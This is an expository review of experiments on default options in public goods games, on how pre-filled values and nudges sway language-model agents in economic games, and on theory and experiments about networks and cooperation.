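In most laboratory games, everyone sits at a screen and has to answer, so a default for people who do nothing would never apply. Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2023), in *Self-nudging is more ethical, but less efficient than social nudging*, solved this by spreading a public goods game over ten days. They recruited 1,080 people from the general population in Germany and put them in fixed groups of four. Each day was one round, with 80 units to divide and a return of 0.4 per contributed unit to every member. Players received an email in the morning and had until about 2 a.m. to log in. They had to type their password each time because the researchers wanted taking part to require a little effort.

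After the first round, the researchers told players their default contribution for days when they didn't log in. For some it was nothing, and for others it was all 80 units. The rest chose their own default and couldn't change it later. The researchers also varied whether players learned the group's average default and whether they learned its average contribution, which made twelve versions of the experiment.

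In the main version, players saw contributions but not defaults. Groups with the zero default began at 41.8 units per player and fell to 29.6, while groups with the full default rose from 36.1 to 40.1. Over the whole game, the full default raised contributions by 26% to 30%, depending on the calculation. It also produced higher contributions than the zero default in the other three versions, although the evidence was weaker when players saw both defaults and contributions (p = 0.07).

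Players who chose their own default most often picked exactly half of their units, and the average was 44%. Only about 7% chose zero, and another 7% chose everything. In the main version, groups of these players contributed no more than groups with the zero default, even though their defaults were higher on average.

### How active players can cancel the gain

If a share s of players is absent, the default is d and active players give A on average, then

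average contribution = (1 − s) × A + s × d.

A higher default adds to the second part, but the gain disappears if active players give less. In *Self-Nudging vs. Social Nudging in Social Dilemmas* (2022), an earlier paper on the 264 people in the main version, Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman reported absences of about 13% under every default. Active players gave about 45% of their units under both imposed defaults, but only 37% when they had chosen their own. The table rounds these figures.

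| Default | Active players give | Part from active players | Part from absent players | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 36 | 31.3 | 0 | 31.3 |
| Full (80) | 36 | 31.3 | 10.4 | 41.7 |
| Self-chosen (about 35) | 30 | 26.1 | 4.6 | 30.7 |

The full default therefore raised contributions mainly because absent players contributed automatically. It didn't lead active players to give more or less. Under self-chosen defaults, absent players added 4.6 units to the average, but active players gave just over 5 units less, which was enough to cancel the gain.

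It is less certain whether active players responded to choosing their own default. The 2022 paper reports their lower contributions as significant. In the 2023 analysis, active players who chose their own default gave 3.2 units less than those with the zero default, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.36), and 5.2 units less than those with the full default (p = 0.09).

Self-chosen defaults may affect contributions by turning a first guess into a personal standard, since most people set their default to exactly what they had given in the first round. Expectations probably matter too. When players could see the average default but not the contributions, those with self-chosen defaults expected more from one another, and their groups gave significantly more than groups with the zero default. However, players stated their expectations after contributing and earned nothing for accuracy,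 so some may have adjusted their answers to match what they had just given.

Absences can also affect active players through the average they see. Under the zero default, each absent player lowers this average, and conditional cooperators may contribute less in response. In the main version, active players' contributions fell by about 1 unit a day under the zero default and did not fall significantly under the full default.

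Under the full default, a player who misses a day contributes 80 units and gets 32 back, ending up 48 units worse off than under the zero default, while each of the other three players gains 32. Few players would have chosen the full default for themselves. In the published version of the study, *Trading off autonomy and efficiency in choice architectures*, Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2025) recommend that a policymaker who wants people to set their own defaults make those defaults public.

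Defaults can also determine what players know. In *Information defaults in repeated public good provision* (2022), Liu, Sonntag and Zizzo varied whether players saw information about contributions by default. Cooperation declined more slowly when they did not see it by default. This makes sense if the decline comes partly from conditional cooperators seeing how little others give.

### How large and lasting is the effect?

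Research on defaults in general suggests a much larger effect than most of these experiments do. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies and found that defaults shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations on average, though results varied widely. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled studies of many kinds of nudges, which change how a choice is presented but not the options or payoffs. They found that defaults and other changes to the structure of a decision often worked better than information or reminders.

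Maier and colleagues replied that journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which inflates the average. After they corrected for this, their estimate for nudges as a whole was close to zero. Szaszi and colleagues objected to relying on any single average, because some nudges can work well while others do nothing. That objection seems right for defaults. Correcting for unpublished studies can cast doubt on whether a pre-filled number changes people's minds, but absent players contribute the default amount automatically.

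The meta-analysis of defaults also mostly measures how many people end up with the default option. The average contribution matters more in a social dilemma, and Bruns and Perino's result shows that more people can end up with the default without the average rising.

For an inaction default, the share of people who don't act gives a reasonable first estimate of how much the default changes contributions. With 13% of players absent, moving the default from 0 to 80 units adds about 10 units per player, while with 2% absent it would add less than 2. The gain can last as long as the default stays in place and people keep missing rounds, as it did for ten days in Germany. Pre-filled values have a smaller and less reliable effect. In Copenhagen, opposite defaults moved contributions by about 2 tokens out of 20, but a cooperative default did not clearly raise contributions compared with a blank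 screen, and on the shared resource its benefit disappeared within a few rounds.

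## Do default options change what language-model agents choose?

A pre-filled value can almost completely determine a language model's answer or leave it unchanged, depending on the model and on the sentence that introduces the value. Montero-Porras and colleagues tested seven models in the common-pool resource game described earlier and in a threshold public goods game. Each model made one decision at a time, with no earlier rounds and no information about the other players.

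In the threshold game, each of four players starts with 50 units and contributes up to 30 of them. If the group's total reaches 60, players keep whatever is left in their accounts. If it falls short, they keep a tenth of it. Four players who give 15 each end up with 35 each. A player who gives nothing while the others give 20 each ends up with 50. If the others give 15 each, the group misses the threshold and that player is left with 5. The article describes a different payoff, in which successful groups get their contributions back, but the prompt doesn't mention a refund.

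The prompt contains an instruction to make the choice the model most prefers, but no instruction to earn as many points as possible, so the pre-filled number may be the clearest guidance the model gets. The number might have less influence on an agent with a definite goal.

### Reading the probabilities behind an answer

A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible token. Normally a researcher sees only the chosen token and has to ask the same question many times to estimate how often the model would give each answer. Some providers also report the probabilities, so a single run is enough.

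The model may write a number one digit at a time. The probability of 18 is then the probability that the answer starts with 1, multiplied by the probability that 8 comes next. Suppose, as an invented example, that these are 0.30 and 0.20 when the prompt shows no default. The model would answer 18 with a probability of 0.06. If pre-filling 18 raises both figures to 0.90, the probability becomes 0.81. Montero-Porras and colleagues call the difference net pull:

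net pull = probability of the value when it is pre-filled − probability of the same value with no default.

Here the net pull is 0.81 − 0.06 = 0.75. A net pull of 0 means the default didn't change how likely the model was to choose the default value, and a negative net pull means the default made that choice less likely.

Net pull counts only answers that exactly match the default, so it would not have counted the students in Copenhagen who replaced the default with a number close to it. The researchers therefore also measured how far the probabilities moved towards the default, and found that wording had broadly similar effects.

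The providers reported only the five most likely tokens at each step. The researchers left out cases where these tokens covered less than 90% of the probability, so the results may underrepresent models that spread their answers over many numbers.

### Four ways to present the same number

Each prompt with a default gave the default value as the model's extraction or contribution for the round, then added one of four sentences. The sentences are shown here with 18 as the value, and the figures are net pulls averaged across models and default values.

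| Wording | Sentence | Resource game | Threshold game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 0.529 | 0.412 |
| Pre-filled | "The value 18 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 0.703 | 0.433 |
| Permissive | "A value of 18 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 0.415 | 0.149 |
| System suggestion | "The system suggests 18; choose your preferred number." | 0.699 | 0.321 |

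Defaults had the least effect under the permissive wording in both games. In the resource game, this wording weakened the effect of all six defaults the researchers tried, which ranged from 0 to 30 tokens, so it weakened helpful defaults as well as harmful ones. Compared with the neutral wording, presenting the default as the system's suggestion strengthened its effect in the resource game but weakened it in the threshold game.

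The experiment can't show which words made the difference, because the sentences differ in several ways at once. All four let the model pick another number, and the last two do so in almost the same terms. The permissive sentence may have less effect because it says only that a value "is shown", while the last one attributes the value to the system.

Rewording can have a large effect on individual models. The next table gives the probability of choosing the pre-filled value in the resource game, without subtracting the probability of choosing that value when there was no default. The value of 18 is close to what four selfish players would each take. There is no reason within the game to choose 26, and if all four players took that much, they would extract 104 tokens and the resource would collapse.

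| Model and pre-filled value | Neutral | Pre-filled | Permissive | System suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, 26 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4, 26 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.1, 26 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1, 18 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 26 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 18 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

Qwen went from almost always choosing 26 to never choosing it. Llama rejected 26 under every wording but accepted 18 under three of the four, so the value mattered too. GPT-5.1 behaved more oddly under the permissive wording: it mostly rejected 18, which is defensible, but still chose 26 almost every time.

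Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than which model receives it, but their figures don't support this ranking. In the resource game, the average net pull of the four wordings ranges from about 0.37 to 0.73 if every model counts equally, while the seven models' averages range from 0.32 to 0.77. In the threshold game, the wordings range from 0.14 to 0.40 and the models from 0 to about 0.6. Gemma 4 31B never responded to a default in that game, although it responded strongly in the resource game. It is safer to conclude that a test of one model with one wording is weak evidence of what would happen if either were changed.

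### Fewer options, and defaults that match the first choice

The researchers also limited the possible answers to 0, 15 and 30, and defaults had less effect in both games. They suggest that each option is easier to justify when there are only three, so the default has less influence on the model.

Part of this effect is arithmetic. If a model is equally likely to choose any of 31 options, each has a probability of about 0.03, and making one the default can raise its probability by at most 0.97. With three options, each starts at 0.33 and the default can add at most 0.67. Net pull can therefore fall when there are fewer options, even if the model chooses the default just as often.

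The same limit affects the comparison between defaults that match the model's first choice and defaults that conflict with it, because a default can add little if the model would probably have chosen that value anyway. With all 31 options and the neutral wording, the average net pull in the resource game was 0.25 for matching defaults and 0.58 for conflicting ones. In the threshold game, the figures were 0.25 and 0.50.

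"First choice" is also imprecise, because the researchers considered only the values they had used as defaults. For GPT-5.4 in the resource game, the supposed first choice was 30. Pre-filling 30 raised its probability by 0.95, so its probability without a default was at most about 0.05. The model must therefore have mostly chosen numbers that the researchers never pre-filled. The same problem affects Llama in the threshold game, where pre-filling its supposed first choice of 15 added 1.00. Without these two cases, the averages for matching defaults fall to about 0.13 and 0.09. The contrast with conflicting defaults is then larger than the reported averages suggest, although the arithmetic limit still explains some of it.

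### From one answer to a group's outcome

A high probability that each agent chooses the default isn't enough to predict how a group will do. Suppose four copies of Qwen play the resource game together, each with 26 pre-filled, and choose independently. If each has a 0.90 probability of choosing 26, all four choose it about 66% of the time. If that probability is 0.27, all four choose it about 0.5% of the time. But if the software always uses the model's most likely answer, identical copies with identical prompts all give the same answer. A small change in wording that makes 26 the most likely answer could then change every copy's choice at once.

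In the threshold game, if three players follow a default of 15 and the fourth gives less, the group misses the target and everyone loses 90% of what they have left. If each player had a 0.90 probability of following the default, about a third of groups would have at least one player who didn't, and those groups would succeed only if somebody else gave enough extra.

In a repeated game, agents would also see what the others had done. Among people, the cooperative default on a shared resource lost its effect within a few rounds. An experiment with single decisions can't show whether the same would happen with models.

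Even for the first decision, models don't simply follow defaults more than people do. Montero-Porras and colleagues compared the models with the first-round choices in the earlier experiment with people:

| Pre-filled value | Change in tokens taken by people | Change in tokens taken by models |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | −1.5 | −5.5 |
| 23 | +5.4 | +3.3 |

The models reacted much more than people to the cooperative default and somewhat less to the selfish one.

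The choice of models is another limitation. The method works only if the provider reveals token probabilities, which ruled out Claude and Gemini. The researchers also turned off the reasoning the GPT models can do before answering. Many agents reason before they act, and two studies of other kinds of decisions suggest that reasoning can change how they respond to a default.

### Does reasoning weaken the pull?

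Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, gave 14 models a game psychologists had already tested with people. A table shows several baskets of prizes. The player knows how many points each type of prize is worth, but not how many of each type a basket contains. The player can spend points to reveal these quantities one at a time, then picks a basket and earns its value minus the points spent.

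In half the rounds of one experiment, the game offered a default basket before the player revealed anything. People ended up with that basket 88% of the time, compared with 51% in rounds without the offer. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini chose it every time. Stronger reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people.

Always accepting the default was a reasonable strategy in this game, because the default was the basket with the most prizes in total and a player who took it immediately spent nothing on looking at the others. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), a preprint covering eight of the models, reports that the four that always took the default earned about 179.5 points each. People earned 174.9, and the best possible strategy earns about 183.6.

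Random suggestions are a better test of whether models follow a cue too readily. In another version, the game recommended a randomly chosen basket at the start and revealed one of its highest numbers for free. People took the recommendation 35% of the time, and most of the older models took it significantly more often. Some of them earned fewer points as a result. GPT-4o earned about 171 points without a suggestion but no more than 159 with one, while people's earnings hardly changed.

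Cherep and colleagues then varied how much three of the stronger models reasoned. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 chose the default 99% of the time. At medium effort, all three models chose it less often than people did. But in the game with defaults, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and more than 100 times as much at medium effort. The extra reasoning would be poor value where the default is usually good.

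More reasoning doesn't weaken every kind of influence. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents, built on six models, shop in a simulated online grocery store. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories. Some versions of the store preselected one product, while others labeled one as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so agents that ignored the promotion would choose the promoted product half the time.

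| Condition | Chose promoted product, no reasoning | Chose promoted product, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No promotion | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Halimeh and colleagues explain the opposite effects by comparing models with people. A default works on people who don't stop to think, while information about other customers works only if people process it. More reasoning would therefore weaken the effect of a default and strengthen the effect of information about other customers.

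Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the selected product 48% of the time, down from 84%. That drop alone would lower a simple average of six models by 6 points, about the size of the whole reported effect. The increase for customer satisfaction is only two points because agents nearly always followed the label already. Following it was also sensible, since the user had stated no preference between the products and high satisfaction is a reason to choose one.

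Neither game was a social dilemma, so it is uncertain how reasoning would change the default effect that Montero-Porras and colleagues measured. Reasoning might lead a model to compare the pre-filled value with the payoff table and reject 26. But if the model treats the value as evidence of what other players will do, reasoning could make it follow the default more closely.

### A limit can attract requests too

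A number in the prompt can change what agents ask for even if nobody offers it as a default or a suggestion. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) had groups of four agents share 100 units of computing capacity. Each agent saw what all four tasks needed and submitted one request. If the requests added up to more than 100, the system reduced them in proportion. It also capped every request at 30, and the two main conditions differed only in whether agents saw that number.

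Abdullah X looked at agents that needed fewer than 30 units. When their goal was to maximise their own payoff, requests for exactly 30 rose from 0 of 256 with the cap hidden to 7 with it visible. When their goal was to maximise the group's total payoff, these requests rose from 2 to 16. A short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced them to zero under both goals.

Counting requests for exactly 30 can exaggerate the change, because an agent seeking as much as possible might have asked for 50 if it couldn't see the cap. But the visible cap also seems to have increased excessive requests in one model. When GPT-4.1 Mini agents pursued the group's total payoff, the average measure of requests beyond need rose from 0.022 to 0.071, and the group's efficiency fell from 0.958 to 0.903. Abdullah X made this comparison after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

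## Which networks favour cooperation in theory?

A network determines who plays with whom, and it can raise cooperation without changing the payoffs of each game. Agents who copy their neighbours tend to end up next to others who behave the same way, so cooperators receive more help than defectors.

In 1992 Nowak and May demonstrated this on a grid. Each cell holds an agent that always cooperates or always defects. The agent plays a simplified prisoner's dilemma with its eight neighbours and with itself. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns T (greater than 1) from a cooperator, and every other payoff is 0. After each round, each agent adopts the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its eight neighbours.

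A lone cooperator disappears at once because it scores only 1 (from playing itself), while each neighbour scores T. A block of cooperators can grow, however. Along a straight border, each cooperator touches five other cooperators and scores 6 with itself included, while each defector touches three cooperators and scores 3T, so the cooperators advance if T is below 2. A defector at the corner of a block of defectors touches five cooperators and scores 5T. The highest-scoring cooperators nearby score 9, so defectors advance at the corner if T is above 1.8.

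When T is between 1.8 and 2, blocks of cooperators and blocks of defectors grow, collide and break up without settling. Cooperators hold about 32% of the cells on average, almost regardless of the starting pattern. If every agent played with every other, defectors would take over. Nowak and May later placed the agents irregularly and let chance decide some of the takeovers, and the two types still coexisted over a wide range of T.

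### Copying successful neighbours

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, looked for a condition that would hold on many networks. They used the donation game, which each agent plays with all k of its neighbours. An agent with i cooperating neighbours earns bi − ck if it cooperates and bi if it defects. Under their main update rule, death–birth updating, a random agent dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place with their own strategy, each with a chance of winning proportional to its fitness. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, point out that this rule can also describe social learning, where an agent reconsiders its strategy and is more likely to adopt that of a successful neighbour.

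An agent's fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff. The results below assume weak selection, meaning that w is small and the game is only one of many things that affect an agent's success. If the game had no effect, a single cooperator placed at random in a population of N agents would eventually take over with probability 1/N. Selection favours cooperation if the game raises that probability above 1/N.

These results depend on agents copying their successful neighbours. An agent that worked out its own best choice would defect on every network. The agents in these models don't do that, nor do they respond to what they expect from others, as conditional cooperators do. Whether people copy successful neighbours has to be tested in experiments.

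### Why b/c has to exceed k

Suppose an agent has just died, and one cooperating neighbour and one defecting neighbour compete for its place. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. The dead agent gave the same to both, so it drops out of the comparison. Write q(C|C) for the probability that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates, and q(C|D) for the probability that a defector's neighbour does. Then, on average,

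cooperator's payoff = b(k − 1) × q(C|C) − ck

defector's payoff = b(k − 1) × q(C|D).

The cooperator does better if the benefit from its extra cooperating neighbours exceeds ck. The number of these extra neighbours, (k − 1) × [q(C|C) − q(C|D)], is exactly one.

To see why, count the links between cooperators. When a cooperator replaces a defector, the network gains one such link to the neighbour whose strategy spread, plus (k − 1) × q(C|D) links to others on average. When a defector replaces a cooperator, one of the k neighbours must be the defector whose strategy spread, so the network loses (k − 1) × q(C|C) links between cooperators. Under weak selection, the two kinds of replacement are almost equally common. Clustering therefore settles where gains and losses match:

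1 + (k − 1) × q(C|D) = (k − 1) × q(C|C).

A cooperator thus has one more cooperating neighbour than a defector has, which is worth b. Subtracting the cost leaves b − ck, and this is positive if

b/c > k.

More neighbours make cooperation harder because the cost rises with each of them, while the advantage from clustering stays at one neighbour.

The argument is based only on pairs of neighbours, not larger patterns, so Ohtsuki and colleagues checked it with simulations of 100 and 500 agents. The rule fitted well, although b/c usually had to be somewhat above k. The fit was worst in networks where the number of neighbours varied between agents and was high on average.

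### Birth before death

Cooperators lose this advantage if the steps happen in the other order. Under birth–death updating, fitter agents reproduce more often and their offspring replace random neighbours, so cooperators and defectors at the border compete directly with their neighbours. Apart from each other, the cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, but the defector also has the cooperator as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same help, and only the cooperator bears the cost of helping. For example, if each has four neighbours, two of them cooperators, and a cooperator gives each neighbour a benefit of 10 at a cost of 1, the cooperator earns 16 and the defector 20.

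A larger benefit doesn't change this, since both receive it. *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) proves that under this order, selection never favours cooperation on any network where all agents have the same number of neighbours, however the cooperators are arranged at the start.

The threshold rises to k + 2 when agents may keep their own strategy, because defectors at the border earn more than the cooperators beside them and so are less likely to switch. In a population without structure, however, the three update rules produce almost the same results.

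### Small groups

The condition b/c > k assumes a population much larger than k. Chen (2013), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, proved an exact version for death–birth updating on a connected network of N agents with k neighbours each. Under weak selection, b/c has to exceed

(N − 2) / (N/k − 2),

and N has to be more than twice k. Otherwise, no ratio is large enough.

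| Agents | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | none | – |
| 12 | 2.5 | 10 | none |
| 20 | 2.25 | 6 | none |
| 100 | 2.04 | 4.26 | 12.25 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 4.02 | 10.18 |

In a small network, the help a cooperator gives soon reaches its own rivals. In the extreme case, everybody plays with everybody, and selection always opposes cooperation once there are at least three agents. Most of the laboratory groups described so far are like this, with four players who all share one pot. Arranging four agents in a ring wouldn't help either. Cooperation needs a benefit-to-cost ratio above 6 in a ring of five, and above 4 in a ring of six. So for a handful of agents, the network is a poor substitute for punishment or some other rule, at least if cooperation can spread only by copying.

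Cooperation may be far from certain even where selection favours it. With 100 agents, four neighbours each, a benefit of 8, a cost of 1 and w = 0.001, Chen's approximation puts the probability that a lone cooperator takes over at about 1.2%, compared with 1% without selection. If half the agents cooperate at the start, in random positions, the probability that everybody ends up cooperating is about 54%, compared with 50% without selection.

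In small networks, the threshold also depends on where the cooperators start. On a ring of eight, Chen and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of 3 for one cooperator, 2.75 for two next to each other and 3.33 for two on opposite sides. Adding a cooperator can therefore raise the threshold, depending on its position. In large networks, the starting arrangement hardly matters because the threshold approaches k for all of them.

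### Thresholds for any network

Agents in real networks rarely all have the same number of neighbours. In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) found the threshold for cooperation on any network, assuming death–birth updating, weak selection and fitness based on each agent's average payoff per neighbour.

Their method traces each agent's strategy back to the neighbour it was copied from, then to the neighbour that agent had copied, and so on. If selection is weak, each step back leads to a nearly random neighbour, so the history is a random walk through the network. When the walks from two agents meet, both strategies come from the same source and must be the same. Agents whose walks meet quickly are therefore likely to behave alike.

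Write t₁, t₂ and t₃ for the average time until two walkers meet if they start at the two ends of a random walk of one, two or three steps. A cooperator's rivals are two steps away, because two agents compete when a neighbour they share dies. Compared with such a rival, a cooperator pays the cost more often, by an amount proportional to t₂. It also receives more help, because its neighbours are one step away from it while the rival's neighbours are three steps away. This advantage is proportional to t₃ − t₁. Selection favours cooperation if b × (t₃ − t₁) exceeds c × t₂, so the threshold is

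b/c > t₂ / (t₃ − t₁),

provided that t₃ is larger than t₁.

For example, suppose the network is a ring of eight agents and one of the two walkers moves one place at each step. Walkers who start d places apart then take d × (8 − d) steps on average to meet, which is 7 steps from one place apart, 12 from two and 15 from three. A one-step walk always ends one place away, so t₁ is 7. A two-step walk returns to its start half the time and otherwise ends two places away, so t₂ is half of 12, or 6. A three-step walk ends one place away three quarters of the time and three places away otherwise, so t₃ is 9. The threshold is therefore 6 / (9 − 7) = 3, as in the table.

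In a star, every agent is linked only to a central hub, so a walk with an odd number of steps always goes from the hub to an outer agent or the reverse. This makes t₃ equal to t₁, and no ratio is large enough to favour cooperation. But if two large stars are joined at their hubs, a ratio above 2.5 is enough, and in a large ring the threshold is only 2. Agents in all these networks have about two neighbours on average, so the average number of neighbours is a poor guide to the threshold.

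The full list of degrees doesn't determine the threshold either. Allen and colleagues note that some networks of six agents have the same degrees (3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1) but different thresholds. In both possible networks, three arms extend from the agent with three neighbours. The threshold is about 3.02 when the arms have one, two and two agents, and about 3.11 when they have one, one and three. The thresholds differ because the walkers take different routes and meet at different times.

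Allen and colleagues also calculated thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents. In 71% of them, selection could favour cooperation if the benefit was large enough, and the required benefit-to-cost ratio was always above the average degree. The share was lower among the smallest networks, at one of the six connected networks of four agents and seven of the 21 with five.

Networks with strong ties between pairs favoured cooperation most. In a large population where each agent interacts equally with five neighbours, the threshold for cooperation is 5. It falls to about 1.9 if each agent interacts with one partner ten times as often as with each of the other four. The stronger tie also makes the partners more likely to copy each other, so more of a cooperator's help goes to someone who returns it. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019)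 calls the corresponding measure the "effective degree", meaning the number of neighbours an agent has in effect.

Sparse links between groups can also help. *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation* (Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues, 2018) starts with two groups of n agents in which everyone is linked to everyone, so neither group alone can favour cooperation. For large n, one direct link between the groups lowers the benefit-to-cost ratio needed to favour cooperation to roughly n², and a chain of two intermediaries lowers it to about 4n. With 50 agents per group, these ratios are about 2,500 and 200. Both are hardly practical, whereas many stars joined at their hubs need a ratio of only about 1.5.

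### Do hubs help?

In simulations published in 2005, Santos and Pacheco found much more cooperation on scale-free networks, in which most agents have few neighbours and a few hubs have very many. Santos (2006) extended the result to several social dilemmas, and in all of them more variation in the number of neighbours favoured cooperation.

Hubs can favour cooperation because having many neighbours lets them earn more than other agents. Suppose the benefit b is 3, the cost c is 1 and a cooperating hub has 50 neighbours, 30 of whom cooperate. The hub receives 90 and gives up 50, for a net payoff of 40. A defector with two cooperating neighbours earns only 6, so agents linked to both will usually copy the hub. As more of its neighbours cooperate, the hub earns still more. A defecting hub may earn even more at first, but its payoff falls as its neighbours copy its defection.

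This depends on adding up payoffs over all neighbours. If agents compare average payoffs per neighbour, the hub has 0.8 and the defector has 3, so the hub is no longer worth copying. *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (Szolnoki, Perc and Danku, 2007) gradually replaced totals with averages. The advantage of scale-free networks shrank steadily until the results matched those for networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. Strategies had mostly spread from agents with many neighbours to agents with few, but full averaging reversed the direction.

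*Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) studied how initially rare cooperators spread. It reports that a higher average degree (more links per agent) reduces cooperation when agents compare total payoffs and increases it when they compare average payoffs.

Charging players for each interaction also weakens hubs, as *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* reports. Charging each player 1 per game in the example would leave the hub with −10 and the defector with 4. The charge doesn't change which choice is better within a game, but the hub pays it 50 times.

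Under weak selection, hubs may be a disadvantage even when payoffs are totals. Konno (2010), in *A Condition for Cooperation in a Game on Complex Networks*, repeated the pair calculation for death–birth updating with unequal degrees. He found that b/c must exceed the average degree of an agent's neighbours, rather than the average degree of all agents. Hubs raise this average because they are neighbours of many agents. If 90 agents have two neighbours each and 10 have 22, the average degree is 4, but the average degree of neighbours is 13. By this rule, cooperation is favoured most when all agents have the same degree and least on scale-free networks.

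Konno's result and Santos and Pacheco's simulations can both be right, because the simulations used strong selection, where payoffs largely decide who gets copied. When selection is weak, a hub's large earnings give it only a slight advantage. Konno's rule is also an approximation. Allen and colleagues found it reasonable for many networks, but thresholds varied considerably among networks with the same average degree of neighbours. The rule fails for the joined stars in their version of the model, where the threshold is 1.5 although most agents' only neighbour is a huge hub. The claim that hubs help cooperation is therefore too general to be useful without the payoff accounting, the strength of selection and how the hubs are connected.

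### When agents can cut links

All of these models keep the links fixed. If agents can drop defectors and look for new partners, cooperators can gain far more than the one extra cooperating neighbour that copying gives them.

Suppose half of a population cooperates, everyone has ten neighbours, b is 3 and c is 1. If partners are random, each agent has five cooperating neighbours, so cooperators earn 5 and defectors earn 15. Now suppose agents have cut links to defectors until cooperators have eight cooperating neighbours and defectors have two. Cooperators then earn 14 and defectors earn 6, so agents who copy higher earners will copy cooperators. On a fixed network where everyone has ten neighbours, b/c would have to exceed 10 to favour cooperation.

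Letting agents replace partners favours cooperation only if they do so quickly enough compared with how quickly they change strategies. A defector then loses its partners before many neighbours have copied it, whereas a network whose links are almost never cut is effectively fixed. *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Dynamical Networks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2010) models both processes, with agents who either imitate a partner or adjust their social ties.

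In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts found that local clustering alone could not sustain cooperation in networks with many links per agent and large differences between agents. Cooperators survived in these networks only if agents could also change their partners. This rewiring partly created the hubs in the model, and differences in the number of links were greatest when the speed of rewiring, relative to that of copying, reached a critical value.

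## Do people cooperate more on some networks than on others?

The theory that networks promote cooperation depends on agents copying neighbours who earn more. People rarely seem to do this, and in most experiments with fixed links, the network's shape had little effect on cooperation. Letting people choose their partners usually has a larger effect.

### A grid and a network with hubs

In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 1,229 high-school students in Spain to one of two large networks. One was a grid of 625 students with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 students with between 2 and 16 neighbours, including a few hubs. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and every other payoff was 0. In each round, students chose whether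 to cooperate or defect with all their neighbours at once, after seeing what each neighbour had done and earned per link in the previous round.

Cooperation started at about 60% on both networks, fell quickly to about 40% and then drifted down to about 30% over 51 rounds. Cooperation levels were nearly identical on the two networks, although many simulations had predicted far more cooperation on networks with hubs. Students with many neighbours didn't clearly cooperate more or less than those with few, but there were too few hubs to be sure.

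The same students then played 59 rounds in which their neighbours changed every round, and cooperation was low from the start. This is weak evidence about the effect of fixed neighbours, because everyone played the fixed network first and may have learned to defect there. The comparison between the grid and the hubs doesn't have this problem.

Smaller experiments gave similar results. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, put people on a grid with four neighbours each and found that fixed neighbours produced no more cooperation than reshuffled ones. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed 400 players from a similar experiment and found that people adjusted their choices in the same way in the 15 groups on a fixed grid as in the 10 groups where neighbours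 kept changing.

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, tested five networks of 24 people. These ranged from separate cliques, whose members were all linked to one another, to a network with random links. Everyone had five neighbours in every network. The network had no significant effect on average contributions.

### People respond to cooperation more than to success

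In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010), people played on a grid with eight neighbours each, and cooperation fell to a low level but did not disappear. Many players were "moody conditional cooperators", whose choice depended on how many neighbours had just cooperated and on their own previous move.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern on both networks they tested. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. Students who had just defected didn't respond this way, and may even have been slightly less likely to cooperate when surrounded by cooperators. Students could see their neighbours' earnings, but differences in earnings didn't predict what they did next.

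The network may not affect how much people who respond like this give on average. Suppose everyone has the same number of neighbours and contributes 2 + 0.8 × (what their neighbours gave on average). Each person counts as a neighbour equally often, so averaging the neighbours' contributions over all players gives the group average. The group's next average is therefore 2 + 0.8 × (its current average), whoever is linked to whom. Clustering makes some people give more and others give less by the same total amount.

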